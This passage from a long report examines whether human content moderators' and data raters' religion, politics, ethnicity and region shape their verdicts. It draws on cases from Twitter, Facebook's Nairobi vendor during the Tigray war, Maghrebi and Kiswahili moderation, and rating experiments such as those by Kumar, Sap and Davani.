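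Their jobs ranged from writing training courses to leading policy teams, so most probably worked more closely on the rules than Olivia or Sklar did. Navaroli warns that the six are not a representative sample. Some interviewees also withdrew because layoffs and the publication of Twitter's internal messages had made it riskier to talk.

Several of the six said their superiors had asked them whether the company should treat the N-word ending in "a" the same as the one ending in "er". Sklar had to apply a distinction of this kind in Austin, and companies might arrive at one through conversations like these. None of the six considered themselves experts on race. Navaroli calls such work "Compelled Identity Labor", meaning that a company treats an employee from a marginalised group as the representative of that whole group.

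One interviewee, given the pseudonym Kai, had to argue that the Confederate flag, which stands for the slaveholding states in the American Civil War, was a hate symbol. A white colleague replied that people had reclaimed the flag and that it wasn't hateful. At first, Kai thought the colleague was joking. We don't learn which of them the company sided with.

Kai had some influence. After the killing of George Floyd in 2020, white colleagues wanted Kai to "cosign" their decisions, and the department's leaders didn't want to make decisions that might offend Kai. Breen never had that effect on SecPol. Kai still had to present the case as a professional argument, without being "married" to it emotionally, and felt awful afterwards. Another interviewee, Avery, enforced the standards accurately at work and needed time afterwards to process what they had seen.

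Kai eventually stopped judging hate speech because making those arguments had become too painful. Some of Rick Roth's moderators left because of the material. If the people who object most strongly tend to leave, the verdicts of those who remain will become more uniform, even though nobody has changed their mind. A developer could wrongly conclude that the rule had become clearer.

*AI Content Moderation, Racism and (de)Coloniality* (2021) argues that racialised people have only trivial input into how platforms moderate with AI. The article relies on public documents, while Navaroli's interviewees say managers constantly asked for their input. Both accounts can be right, since a company may often ask for advice but seldom follow it. Kai told Black newcomers, "You are not going to fix racism by doing policy."

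### Closer to the policy team

FanBase offers the best evidence that moderators near the policy team have more say. Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 members of its in-house moderation team in 2020. The team's roughly forty members earned an average of $90,000 a year. FanBase expected experienced moderators to handle 500 tickets a week, which Miguel in Phoenix could get through in less than two days. One moderator, Amir Bahar, told the researchers, "Trust and Safety at FanBase makes the rules." The head of policy wanted moderators to think of themselves as federal judges, who decide cases but can also strike down a bad law.

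After the 2020 American election, right-wing chat rooms spread the false claim that Donald Trump's opponents had stolen it, and the moderators debated whether to act against the users, the rooms or neither. Adrian Williams, who took part, said everyone on the team seemed to lean left. Williams thought they were being too lenient because they feared seeming biased against the right. The team also had to consider whether its politics were making the issue more emotional than it should be. After an hour or two they hadn't really reached a conclusion, though Williams thought they had ended up warning some users.

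In this case, the same conviction could lead a moderator to different verdicts. A moderator who dislikes the far right may want to close the room, or she may leave it open because she distrusts her own dislike. Similarly, a devout moderator in Manila who worries about being prudish might allow more nudity than a colleague with no religion.

On extremism, FanBase and its moderators wanted much the same thing, so the case can't cleanly show whether being close to the policy team gives moderators power. A few years earlier, white supremacists had used the platform to plan a violent event, and the press had reported it widely. Tate Bronson, a Jewish supervisor, said this was a large part of why they had wanted to work there. Bahar would rather be too strict than have someone die and FanBase end up in the newspaper. By contrast, Breen was asking MegaTech for a restriction that the company expected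 would lose it users, if Roberts is right about MegaTech's motives.

The 19 workers Roberts and colleagues relied on were also inclined to speak well of FanBase. Ten had been there for seven months or less, and many were comparing it with worse jobs. Their account of the election debate is still credible, since it makes the team look confused.

Physical distance probably matters less than a moderator's status and the size of the team. In her Council on Foreign Relations talk, Roberts described contractors in Silicon Valley who sit next to engineers or down the hall from them but wear different-coloured badges. Breen, who was on a temporary contract, met SecPol every week but did not get the rule changed. Facebook's own staff and its subcontracted moderators both worked in Dublin, where the Irish Times put average pay at about €161,000 for the staff in 2019 and about €25,000 for people in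 content review.

Size mattered even within FanBase. When Bahar joined, the team had 13 or 14 people, and about ten of them could sit in a circle, talk for 20 minutes and agree on what to do without writing anything down. This no longer worked with forty people, and the company set up a formal policy team. A vendor with hundreds of moderators in another country could hardly make decisions the way FanBase first did, however much it respected their opinions.

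Moderators at vendors do argue, but often only about whether a verdict fitted the rule. According to a report from NYU Stern, New York University's business school, disputes with quality-control reviewers take up outsourced moderators' time and attention and sour the atmosphere. Winning such a dispute does not change the rule. Sklar believed that Facebook would never have an effective policy unless moderators helped to shape it. He published his criticisms in a letter the morning after he resigned.

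None of these sources records how often moderators get a rule changed, so the evidence for FanBase's openness comes from what its staff said. A senior position doesn't guarantee success either. Navaroli, who held a much higher post than Breen, told Congress that Twitter had ignored her warnings before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

Members of a policy team may also write their convictions into the rules. Navaroli quotes a contract moderator from Roberts's book who had noticed that the company's rules seemed to vary by region and suspected that someone on the in-house team was "just passionate about the issues in the Middle East". If that guess was right, one employee's conviction decided how moderators had to treat posts from a whole region, and their verdicts would reflect that conviction whether or not they shared it.

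## Moderators in Nairobi and North Africa judging their own region's conflicts

Moderators in Manila mostly judge posts about other countries' politics, although the Duterte supporter in *The Cleaners* sorted photographs of dead Filipinos. In Nairobi, Ethiopian moderators reviewed posts about the civil war in their own country while it was being fought, and one of them recognised his friends among the dead.

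### The Nairobi office

In February 2019 Sama, a Californian company that mainly labels data for AI, announced moderation jobs in Nairobi for more than 200 young Africans. It recruited mostly from nine countries, including Kenya, Ethiopia, Somalia and Nigeria, according to Data Workers' Inquiry (2024), a project in which data workers report on their own jobs. The client was Facebook, and Nairobi Law Monthly's *Meta and Sama face legal action in Kenya* describes the office as the centre of its moderation for sub-Saharan Africa.

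Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes an Ethiopian moderator she calls Wabe. He was 27 and had taught science to university students before leaving Ethiopia. At Sama he had 60 to 70 seconds for each item, more than three times as long as the moderators Chatterjee's team studied in India had. In January 2022, a few weeks into the job, he opened a Facebook livestream in which attackers were killing dozens of Ethiopians. When he looked at the faces, he recognized "people I grew up with," he told Hellerstein. His supervisor refused him a five-minute break, so he walked out and cried for 20 minutes.

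The scene doesn't include a decision on the video. A moderator might delete such footage as gore or want to keep it up as evidence of a crime. Someone who has lost friends could feel strongly either way, wanting to spare the victims' families or to show the world who the killers were. Even if we knew which side of the war Wabe was on, we couldn't predict what he would do with the footage.

Most of the office's work was probably less personal. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), quotes a former moderator in Kenya who judged posts from Norway, the United States and Zimbabwe. Any post in English could enter the queue.

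Sama gave up moderation for Meta in January 2023, and more than 180 moderators lost their jobs. Another vendor, Majorel, briefly took over. By 2024 moderators were telling Elswah that Meta had moved the work to Ghana, though nobody had officially confirmed this. Most of what we know about Nairobi's Facebook moderators therefore covers 2019 to 2023, a period that includes the whole war in Ethiopia.

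### Verdicts on the Tigray war

The war began in 2020 and lasted two years. Ethiopia's federal government and its allies fought the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), a party based in the northern region of Tigray. An estimated 600,000 people died. About six percent of Ethiopians live in Tigray.

In November 2021 militiamen murdered Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, after Facebook posts had called him a traitor and urged people to kill him. One of Meta's "trusted partners", outside organisations that alert the company to dangerous posts, had repeatedly warned it about the threats. Meta failed to act, according to a summary of Insider's investigation by the Online Journalism Awards. Amare's son is among those suing the company. *Ethiopians file lawsuit against Meta over hate speech in Tigray war* (Anna, 2022) reported the claim that Facebook had promoted hate speech as well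 as allowing it.

These accounts accuse Meta of neglect, though a Tigrayan reader might suspect that a moderator in Nairobi left the threats up because he was on the other side. There is good evidence for neglect. The International Crisis Group cites leaked company documents showing that Facebook's software could not adequately detect hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, Ethiopia's most widely used languages. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook's Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia* recounts that Facebook first translated its public standards into those languages after riots in 2020.

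The Crisis Group also repeats a press report that Facebook had one moderator for every 64,000 Ethiopians. That ratio is very unlikely to be right as worded, because Ethiopia has well over 100 million people. Facebook would have had more than 1,500 moderators for the country, many times the number Sama planned to hire for its whole office. The reporters probably counted Facebook users rather than inhabitants. By either count, the moderators who read Amharic or Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, had far more posts than they could review.

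A decision can also help one side unintentionally. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, considered a post that accused an ethnic group of complicity in mass atrocities. It called the explanation for restoring the post "lacking detail and incorrect" and applied a rule against unverifiable rumours that could lead to violence. Members of the accused group might well have seen the restoration as biased, but the Board criticised the explanation for using the wrong rule.

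The closest evidence on ethnicity comes from a study by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and several universities, which Iyer (2025) summarises in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*. The researchers interviewed 15 people who had moderated for a large platform through a vendor they call OutModeration. When moderators disagreed about a post, the vendor decided by majority vote. The researchers conclude that the "larger ethnic or gender group consistently wins", whether or not it is right.

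Suppose five Ethiopians, one of them Tigrayan, vote on a post about the war. If the Tigrayan sees a call to violence but the other four see an ordinary political insult, the post stays up. The four may be loyal to the government, or they may never have heard the word used as a threat. The finding covers gender as well as ethnicity, which suggests the problem is partly that minorities are outvoted, and not only that people take sides in a war.

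The claim rests on interviews, and Iyer reports no count of votes. DAIR also campaigns on the subject and has called for public pressure on social media companies. The accounts discussed here contain no example of a moderator deciding a post about Tigray out of loyalty to his own side. That is weak evidence that it never happened, since a moderator who told an interviewer about it would be admitting misconduct.

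### What "Woyane" means

Nuredin Ali, one of the DAIR researchers, gives the example of "Woyane" in Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*. The word means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya, but Eritreans and other Ethiopians may use it for the TPLF. During the war, the government and its allies often used the Amharic form to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the TPLF, according to allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*.

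The difference matters because platforms may protect an ethnic group more strongly than a political party. An Eritrean moderator may read "drive out the Woyane" as an attack on a party and leave it up, while a Tigrayan moderator may read it as a threat to her family and delete it. Both could be applying the same rule honestly and still look partisan to each other.

The study's own annotators learned about these meanings only when they discussed why they had labelled a post differently. The seven annotators, who included activists, journalists and a former moderator, spent four months judging Twitter posts against a codebook based on the platform's rules. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social media platforms “failed to adequately moderate genocidal content” during Tigray war* reports a sample of 340 posts, drawn from 5.5 million. Each annotator judged 55 posts a week and was supposed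 to spend no more than an hour on them. That is about 65 seconds a post, roughly what Wabe had, though he worked at that pace for eight hours a day.

The annotators disagreed on 71 percent of the posts before discussing them and on 40 percent afterward. Discussion therefore settled more than two-fifths of the disagreements, and at least some of those it settled must have come from missing knowledge, such as what a word means in a neighboring country. Majority voting would have been a poor substitute, because 51 percent of the labels it produced differed from those the group reached through discussion.

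The remaining disagreements are harder to explain. Annotators who had heard the same explanation may still have disagreed because they had different loyalties, or different ideas of what counts as dehumanising, which they struggled to agree on. Some posts may also have been unclear. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. Iyer notes that one annotator sometimes persuaded all the others, and a confident speaker can do that without being right.

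An auditor would need correct answers to check moderators' decisions, and scholars disagree about the war itself. Ali calls it a genocide of Tigrayans that social media helped bring about. Abbink, of the African Studies Centre in Leiden, attributes the wartime disinformation first to the TPLF and its sympathisers and later, to a lesser extent, to the government. An auditor who agreed with Ali and one who agreed with Abbink might well mark different decisions as mistakes.

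### Moderators from one Arab country judging another

Moderators in North Africa often judge posts from countries that share their language but not their dialect. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) reports interviews with six moderators from vendors in the Maghreb, the region that includes Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. Their employers assigned them posts from anywhere in the Arab world, so a Tunisian could get a video from the Gulf. Even people from neighbouring countries can misunderstand each other, for example because *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia.

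Recruits take a test on dialects, but moderators told CDT that it was easy to pass. A TikTok moderator had between 20 seconds and a minute to judge each of about 170 videos a day. One moderator said that most of the team's errors came from not understanding the language, and that the company ignored the problem. Six moderators are too few to establish what share of errors had this cause, but this moderator had little reason to invent an explanation that made the team look incompetent.

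Religious phrases can be easier to understand across borders than everyday words. Creators in the Maghreb noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allahu akbar", meaning "God is the greatest". Arabs say it in prayer and to express joy, though terrorists have used it too. Almost any Arabic-speaking moderator would know this, whatever her dialect. A researcher at a social media company thought such results occurred because nobody was there to object while the models were being trained. In this case, the knowledge a moderator gained from her upbringing would probably have helped the software more than any bias from it would have harmed it.

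Meta's rules may determine how political posts are moderated, whatever the moderator believes. A former employee told Elswah that Meta basically put together its list of dangerous individuals and organisations from American, European Union and British lists, and that any bias in it came from those sources. A Moroccan moderator who deletes a post supporting a listed group may be following American foreign policy while privately sympathising with the group.

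*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) combines the studies of Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili with studies of Tamil and Quechua, an indigenous language of the Andes. It draws on 69 interviews with moderators, company staff, creators and others, and on a survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. Of those surveyed, 41 percent said a platform had removed or restricted their posts. The share was the same in the Maghreb, but only 22 percent among Kiswahili speakers in Kenya and Tanzania.

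In the Maghreb, survey respondents whose posts had disappeared most often blamed politics, and many mentioned the war in Gaza. The Kiswahili speakers most often thought they had broken the rules. The survey is good evidence of distrust, but it can't show bias among moderators, because a user who loses a post rarely learns whether a person or a program removed it. Local partner organisations distributed the survey, so the respondents may be more interested in digital rights than most users.

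### Kenyans judging Tanzanians

Kiswahili has a similar problem. "Shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania, but in Kenya it more likely means "gay". The vendors in Nairobi hired Kenyans, and a handful of people with family ties to Tanzania, to judge posts from both countries. "They just assumed that, 'Swahili is just Swahili,'" a former moderator told Elswah.

A Kenyan moderator who deletes a Tanzanian woman's greeting to her *shoga* may believe she is removing an anti-gay insult, because Kenyans use the word as a slur for gay people, while Tanzanian women use it for a female friend. An outsider who knew only that the moderator was a churchgoer might conclude that she deleted the greeting because she disapproved of homosexuality. The record of the deletion would fit both explanations, although the actual cause would be the word's different meanings in the two countries.

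Moderators who were unsure could ask the quality analyst, but he was Kenyan too. He would tell them to decide and raise the question at the next training session. If their decision was wrong, they still lost points. If the analyst misread a word in the same way, the audit would miss the mistake, a weakness Miguel had pointed out in Phoenix. Such a misreading is a shared bias, an error that many people make in the same direction, and it can happen without any moral conviction.

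Translation software might confirm a Kenyan moderator's misreading of a Tanzanian phrase rather than correct it. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on moderation tools for the same four languages. Tanzanian researchers told them that Google Translate favoured Sheng, a Kenyan slang that mixes Swahili and English, over the standard Swahili of Tanzania.

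### Short sleeves and khat

Meta, YouTube and X each apply largely the same rules everywhere. Moderators found uniform rules easier to learn, and company staff told CDT that uniformity made it harder for governments to dictate what stays up. But under these rules, moderators in the Maghreb had to approve pictures that people around them would consider immodest. Like Breen with the blackface videos in California, they sometimes had to leave up posts they disapproved of.

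TikTok adapts some of its rules to regional norms, which moderators can enforce without sharing. It divided the Middle East and North Africa into three zones, and a video of a woman in short sleeves could stay up if it came from Tunisia but not if it came from the Gulf. One moderator had instructions to measure how many centimetres of cleavage a video showed. A Tunisian moderator who has no objection to short sleeves would still have to remove the Gulf video, so her decision would look the same as a strict believer's.

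Local rules are harder to remember. TikTok allowed videos of khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, from Kenya, where it is a cash crop, but not from Tanzania. Moderators told CDT that they often forgot which interpretation applied to which country, and some could not recall the details during the interview. TikTok also merged two of its Arab zones, only one of which had allowed short sleeves. Experienced moderators wrote their own lists of interpretations for new colleagues, much as moderators in India kept private lists of dos and don'ts. A moderator who forgets the official rule may judge by what seems decent to her, so rules meant to respect local culture could give her own culture more influence.

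Local rules can also protect the people in power. Elswah and her co-authors warn that adapting rules to national norms may suppress posts about women's rights or gay people. Even a moderator from that country who wanted to defend such posts would then be going against the rules.

### Knowing the slur and having a stake

A Swahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that people used the word *madoadoa* ("spots") to spread hatred during the violence around Kenya's 2007 election. In the 2022 election, they used words from a popular song, "Sipangwi", whose title means "I am not told what to do". Neither term would look hateful to someone who knew only its dictionary meaning. Tekendra Parmar, who reported on Ethiopia for Insider, likewise said in WNYC Studios' *Ethiopian NGOs Say Facebook Ignored Warnings About Hate Speech* that hate speech is usually coded and takes regional expertise to recognise.

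The people who know such a code best often belong to the group it threatens or the group that uses it. If a platform excluded both to stay neutral, its remaining moderators would read "spots" without recognizing the code. That seems worse than risking partisan decisions, at least while a country is at war, because a colleague who knows what the word means can overrule a partisan moderator, but nobody can correct the error if none of the moderators know the code.

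People with a stake in a conflict can still distinguish a rule from their own opinion. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab annotators judged Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, first by Facebook's standards and then by their own opinion. Most found that the posts did not break the standards. They also thought that most of the posts should have stayed up, including some that they thought broke a rule. They largely agreed about removing hate speech but disagreed about other topics, especially pro-Palestinian posts. The annotators could say that a post broke a rule but should stay up, while a moderator's verdict can't record both judgments. Their answers don't establish whether they or Facebook read the standards correctly, since both had an interest in the answer.

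JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million users, assigns Rwandans to moderate posts from Rwanda and does the same for other countries. A member of its team said that knowing the local context helps the platform refuse governments that want criticism removed, because staff can see why an official is complaining. Digital rights activists praise the results, though Elswah and colleagues don't compare the platform's error rate with anyone else's. A Rwandan moderator may also have relatives in Rwanda whom an angry official could retaliate against.

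A larger platform could test its moderators for partiality with pairs of posts that differ only in which group they attack. It would have to explain the slurs first, because a Tigrayan moderator who caught an insult against Tigrayans but missed one against Amharas, another Ethiopian group, might look biased when she had never heard the second word. If she still deleted only the insult against Tigrayans after the explanation, loyalty would be the more likely reason. "Woyane" has no exact counterpart for other groups, so the test would work better for plain threats than for coded ones.

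Local knowledge is also of little use if the moderator who has it can't change the verdict. Data & Society reports that moderators risk their pay and jobs when they object to how the company handles a post. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux et al., 2026) cites earlier research showing that vendors give more weight to quality analysts than to moderators, even when the moderators know more about the subject. An analyst who knows less about Tigray may therefore overrule a Tigrayan moderator who understands a threat.

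Five of the study's seven authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union, so they have a side in the dispute, but they obtained documents from the vendors. European data-protection law lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Moderators in Kenya and Nigeria could use this law because their employers' data passed through Europe. They found that their contracts did not clearly describe their tasks. The vendors had made them sign strict confidentiality agreements without giving them a copy, so a moderator who wanted to tell a researcher about a wrong verdict could not check what she had promised to keep secret.

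## Experiments on whether a rater's religion and politics change the label

To test whether faith affects a label, researchers give the same comments to many raters, the people who label posts for a dataset or an experiment, then ask about their beliefs and compare the labels. Interviewers have rarely been able to make this comparison with moderators, who get different posts from different queues and may work under different versions of the rulebook.

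Although researchers can randomly choose which comments each rater sees, they can't randomly assign religious belief. Religious raters may also be older than the others or more likely to have children. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have recorded, but a difference they didn't ask about could still explain the result, even if they recruit more raters.

### How important religion is to the rater

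Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan in batches of 20, using a five-step scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments. The researchers had deliberately included many borderline comments, and all five raters gave the same rating to only 15 percent of the comments.

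Religion made more difference than any other trait the researchers reported. Raters who called religion "very important" to them had 1.84 times the odds of finding a comment at least moderately toxic, compared with raters who called it "not important". If the "not important" group flagged 20 comments in 100, the "very important" group would flag about 32. Even raters who called religion "not too important" had 1.22 times the odds of the "not important" group. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for other raters, and 1.33 times as high for parents as for people without children. Conservative and liberal raters hardly differed.

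This is the best evidence in the report so far that religious people label posts differently, but it doesn't explain why. Religious raters were more likely than others to apply every category of toxicity, and the increase was largest for profanity and threats. If modesty were the reason, they should have been stricter mainly about swearing and sex, since death threats aren't especially offensive to Christians. Perhaps religious raters take hostility more seriously in general, or are more willing to give high ratings.

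*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) followed up the finding by checking whether the whole crowd also considered a comment worse when a group of raters gave it a higher score. The match was poorest in groups for whom religion was important. These raters may have given high scores rather freely, or they may have been reacting to something most raters didn't mind, such as blasphemy, in which case the poor match would reflect a real conviction. Groups of LGBTQ+ raters showed the same pattern, and they may well notice insults that other people miss.

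A stricter reanalysis makes the religious effect look less certain. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) studied four collections of ratings, including the one by Kumar's team. Their statistical model gives every rater and every comment a separate baseline, so that a few very harsh raters or nasty comments aren't mistaken for a difference between groups. They ran it on three random portions of Kumar's data, about 16 percent of the total. Only two answers predicted the toxicity score in all three portions: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment, and whether she thought the site should remove it. The importance a rater placed on religion mattered only in combination with her answer about removal.

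The reanalysis is more convincing as a warning against reading much into a single dataset than as a refutation of Kumar's team. The smaller samples make real effects harder to detect, as Maurer and colleagues point out. Including the answer about removal in the model can also hide an effect of religion. Suppose a devout rater wants a comment removed because of her faith and therefore also rates it as toxic. Once the model includes her answer about removal, her religion will add little to the prediction, although it is the reason for both answers.

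In another of the four collections, Hindu raters seemed to react differently to comments full of slang and misspellings. It turned out that more Hindu raters had happened to get such comments, and they tended to rate them as not hateful. A researcher who trusted the first result might have wrongly attributed the difference to religion.

A rater can also find a comment toxic and still believe that people should be free to post it. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, 30 percent of the raters would never have removed a comment from a platform, and a tenth of those people had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". Moderators can hold the same belief, but they still have to decide whether to remove the comment.

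### Racist posts, dialect and swearing

The finding that conservatives and liberals hardly differ is surprising, since Americans argue about online speech along party lines. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) offer a likely explanation in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They chose 15 posts, five with racist remarks about Black people, five in African American English, and five with swearing that insulted nobody. All 641 raters, again in the United States, judged every post. They also answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes, such as how much they valued tradition and whether they thought hate speech did harm.

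Raters' beliefs predicted fairly well how they rated the racist posts, such as "Where is white history month?" The researchers measured racist beliefs with an established questionnaire about resentment of minorities and the denial of racial inequality. The higher people scored on it, the less racist they found the posts. The correlation was -0.57, on a scale where -1 would mean that the belief score predicted the rating perfectly and 0 that it didn't help at all. Squaring the correlation shows that about a third of the variation in ratings goes along with these beliefs.

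More conservative raters tended to rate posts as less racist (a correlation of -0.44, or about a fifth of the variation in ratings). Raters more attached to tradition, the attitude in the study closest to religious devotion, did too, but the link was weaker (-0.24, or about 6 percent). These shares overlap because many of the same people hold both views. A rater's own race mattered less than these beliefs. Black raters found the racist posts about a quarter of a point more offensive on a five-point scale than white raters did, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found them.

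The conservative raters tended to find the posts in African American English more toxic than liberals did, and both conservatives and traditionalists were stricter about swearing. In a random mixture of comments, this strictness could largely cancel out their leniency about other posts, which may be why Kumar's team found no difference between conservatives and liberals. A vendor that tested its moderators on such a mixture could conclude that their politics didn't matter, even though some were letting racist posts through and others were deleting harmless ones.

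The first study used only fifteen posts, all picked by hand, so the researchers ran a second with 571 posts and 173 raters, with six raters per post. Raters who scored higher on racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist and less offensive. These results make it easier to imagine what Max Breen's colleagues at MegaTech might have said about the blackface videos if the company had asked for their opinions instead of a decision.

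Raters' party loyalty can also have a statistically clear but small effect on their labels. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) had Democrats, Republicans and independents label comments about regretting a COVID-19 vaccination. Their party influenced how they classified a comment's subject, but had no detectable influence on whether they thought the writer was vaccinated or felt regret. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. When classifying the subject, Democrats and Republicans had a kappa of 0.51 with each other, the same as all the raters together, so they mostly disagreed for reasons unrelated to party.

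### Care, purity and authority

A person's religion and party only roughly indicate what they believe. Two Catholics, for example, may disagree about whether an insult does any harm. Some psychologists therefore ask people directly about their moral concerns. According to moral foundations theory, a widely used approach, people everywhere base their moral judgments on a few basic intuitions but weigh them differently.

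The current questionnaire has 36 statements and covers six foundations. Care is concern about hurting others, physically or emotionally, and one of its statements is "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard". People who score high on Equality want everyone to be treated alike and end up with the same, while Proportionality is the view that rewards should match contributions. Authority includes respect for legitimate leaders and tradition. Loyalty means standing by one's own group against others, and Purity means avoiding what contaminates the body or spirit.

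Some moderators in *The Cleaners* would fit easily into this scheme. The young woman who wanted to keep sin off social media was talking about Purity. Her objection that a painting degraded Donald Trump sounded more like Authority.

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) tested whether people with such concerns rate comments more strictly. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate 40 English comments each, from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and then to fill in the moral questionnaire. Five of the 40 comments were harmless, and the researchers excluded anyone who called one of these offensive. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each comment. The team later released the ratings as a dataset, described in *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024).

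Two of the six foundations, Care and Purity, helped to explain why some regions gave stricter ratings than others, but the effects were small. A rater who scored one point above her country's average on Care gave ratings 0.14 points higher on a five-step scale, compared with 0.05 points for Purity. The moral scores run from 1 to 5, so the largest possible difference in Care would raise a rating by a little under 0.6 points, and the largest in Purity by about 0.2. In the group containing China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, raters with high scores on these two foundations were, if anything, more lenient.

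The effect of Care has also been more consistent. When Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters in this dataset into two halves, Care was the only personal trait that predicted the ratings in both. The strictest rater may therefore be worried about people getting hurt rather than prudish, and a devout moderator in Manila and an atheist in Los Angeles could be equally worried about that. Melinda Green, who looked for hateful Bible verses to delete, might well have scored high on Care and low on Purity.

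But the comments in this experiment had little to do with Purity. Other raters had already judged them for toxicity, and many insulted people or mentioned groups such as Muslims or gay people. The experiment included no nude paintings or pictures of women in bikinis. People who care a great deal about purity might differ much more from others over a photograph of a naked body than over a rude remark about feminists, so the small effect doesn't settle the arguments about Catholic or Indian moderators.

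### Differences between countries and within them

Raters in the Arab countries gave the highest average scores, 1.19 on a scale that starts at 0, followed by raters in Latin America with 1.13. The lowest average scores, 0.80, came from Oceania and from the group that includes China and Japan. Scores differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The gaps between individual countries were larger. Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina all averaged more than 1.2, and China averaged less than 0.6, although the Chinese raters were an unusual group because two-thirds were between 30 and 50 years old.

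These differences are much smaller than the differences between people in the same country. Davani and colleagues calculated that individual raters accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, their country for 2.9 percent and their region for 0.7 percent. Individuals therefore accounted for about eleven times as much as country and region together. The rest of the variation presumably came from the comments themselves and from chance. A rater's nationality alone is a poor predictor of how she will judge a comment.

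Raters from the same region didn't agree much with each other either. Their agreement scores, which work much like kappa, were between 0.09 and 0.14. Grouping raters by moral views instead of region didn't reliably raise agreement. When Davani and colleagues sorted them into six groups by how similarly they answered the questionnaire, agreement within the groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18.

This weakens the case for explaining moderators' decisions by nationality, as some vendors, American moderators and the directors of *The Cleaners* have done. If the results from raters elsewhere also apply to moderators, a firm that wants moderators with particular values would do better to test each applicant than to choose a country.

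A small difference between countries can still matter if a platform gets all its labels from one place. If a hundred Egyptians rate thousands of comments, the harsh and lenient raters will largely cancel each other out. But Egyptians are on average a few tenths of a point stricter than the Dutch, and averaging their ratings won't remove that shared bias. The 39.5 percent also includes more than moral conviction, since some people avoid the ends of any scale and some were probably tired or in a bad mood when they took the survey.

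The comments that divided regions most did not simply divide religious countries from secular ones. One comment asked whether growing American support for abortion, same-sex marriage and even theft could "change God's law an iota". Most raters in the Arab countries, the Indian group, Latin America and North America found this offensive. Most in Western Europe, Oceania, East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa did not, although the two sub-Saharan countries in the study, Nigeria and Ghana, are among the most religious in the world. Raters who found the comment offensive may also have had opposite reasons, since one person could resent the attack on gay couples and another the suggestion that God's law might change.

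Raters from different regions disagreed more about comments that mentioned a religious, sexual or gender group than about other comments. Raters could also say that they hadn't understood a comment. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so for about 6 percent of comments, compared with 2 to 4 percent elsewhere. Raters in the other regions were probably more willing to guess, since Americans and Australians are unlikely to understand English worse than Brazilians do. Some of what looks like a moral difference may therefore come from wrong guesses about what a comment meant, for example when it was an American joke.

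### Chatbot answers and generated images

Several newer datasets apply the same method to what AI systems produce. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains chatbot conversations that many people rated for safety. Most datasets keep only one answer for each item, but DICES keeps all the votes, so a developer can see whether younger and older raters, for example, disagreed about a conversation. It compares raters by race or ethnicity, age and gender. These traits are much easier to record than convictions, but they may predict ratings less well, as Sap's team found with race.

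*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset of images generated from text and rated by both a diverse group of people and "policy raters", who assess images against a policy. Black raters agreed with the policy raters about bias more closely than other groups did. Latinx raters disagreed more about explicit images. We can't infer from the raters' ethnicity that religion explains this difference, even though many Latin Americans are Catholic.

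DIVE could have been a good test of how raters' opinions differ from a policy, but the researchers collected no demographic information about the policy raters. If those raters were all of the same age or background, a difference between them and the other raters might come from who they were and not from the policy.

The raters could also explain their decisions in comments, which moderators rarely get to do. *Just a strange pic* (2025) studied such comments on generated images and found that people wrote them more often when they judged an image harmful. The comments help explain why some raters object to an image, but fewer come from raters who saw the same image and didn't object.

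### Filipino raters

Companies have sent a lot of moderation work to Manila, but none of the experiments described so far compares Filipinos in the Philippines with other raters. The study of 21 countries included Singapore and Vietnam but not the Philippines. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared 1,061 raters in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States.

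There is no reason to assume that Filipinos would rate like Argentines or Mexicans just because Spain brought Catholicism to all three countries. Latin America had the second-highest average, but the Arab countries, which are mostly Muslim, scored higher still, so Catholicism alone can't explain why these raters were strict.

Filipinos do label data for other purposes. People from Manila, northern Luzon and Davao worked on the Tagalog part of *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of sentences for testing hate speech software in Southeast Asian languages. One sentence says that hating a group shows how misguided you are, which software may mistake for hatred because of its wording. The aim was to find mistakes in software, so the project needed raters who would apply its definition of hate speech, whatever their own views. It briefed them on that definition and screened them with a sample task. Their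 average age was just under 21 across all the languages.

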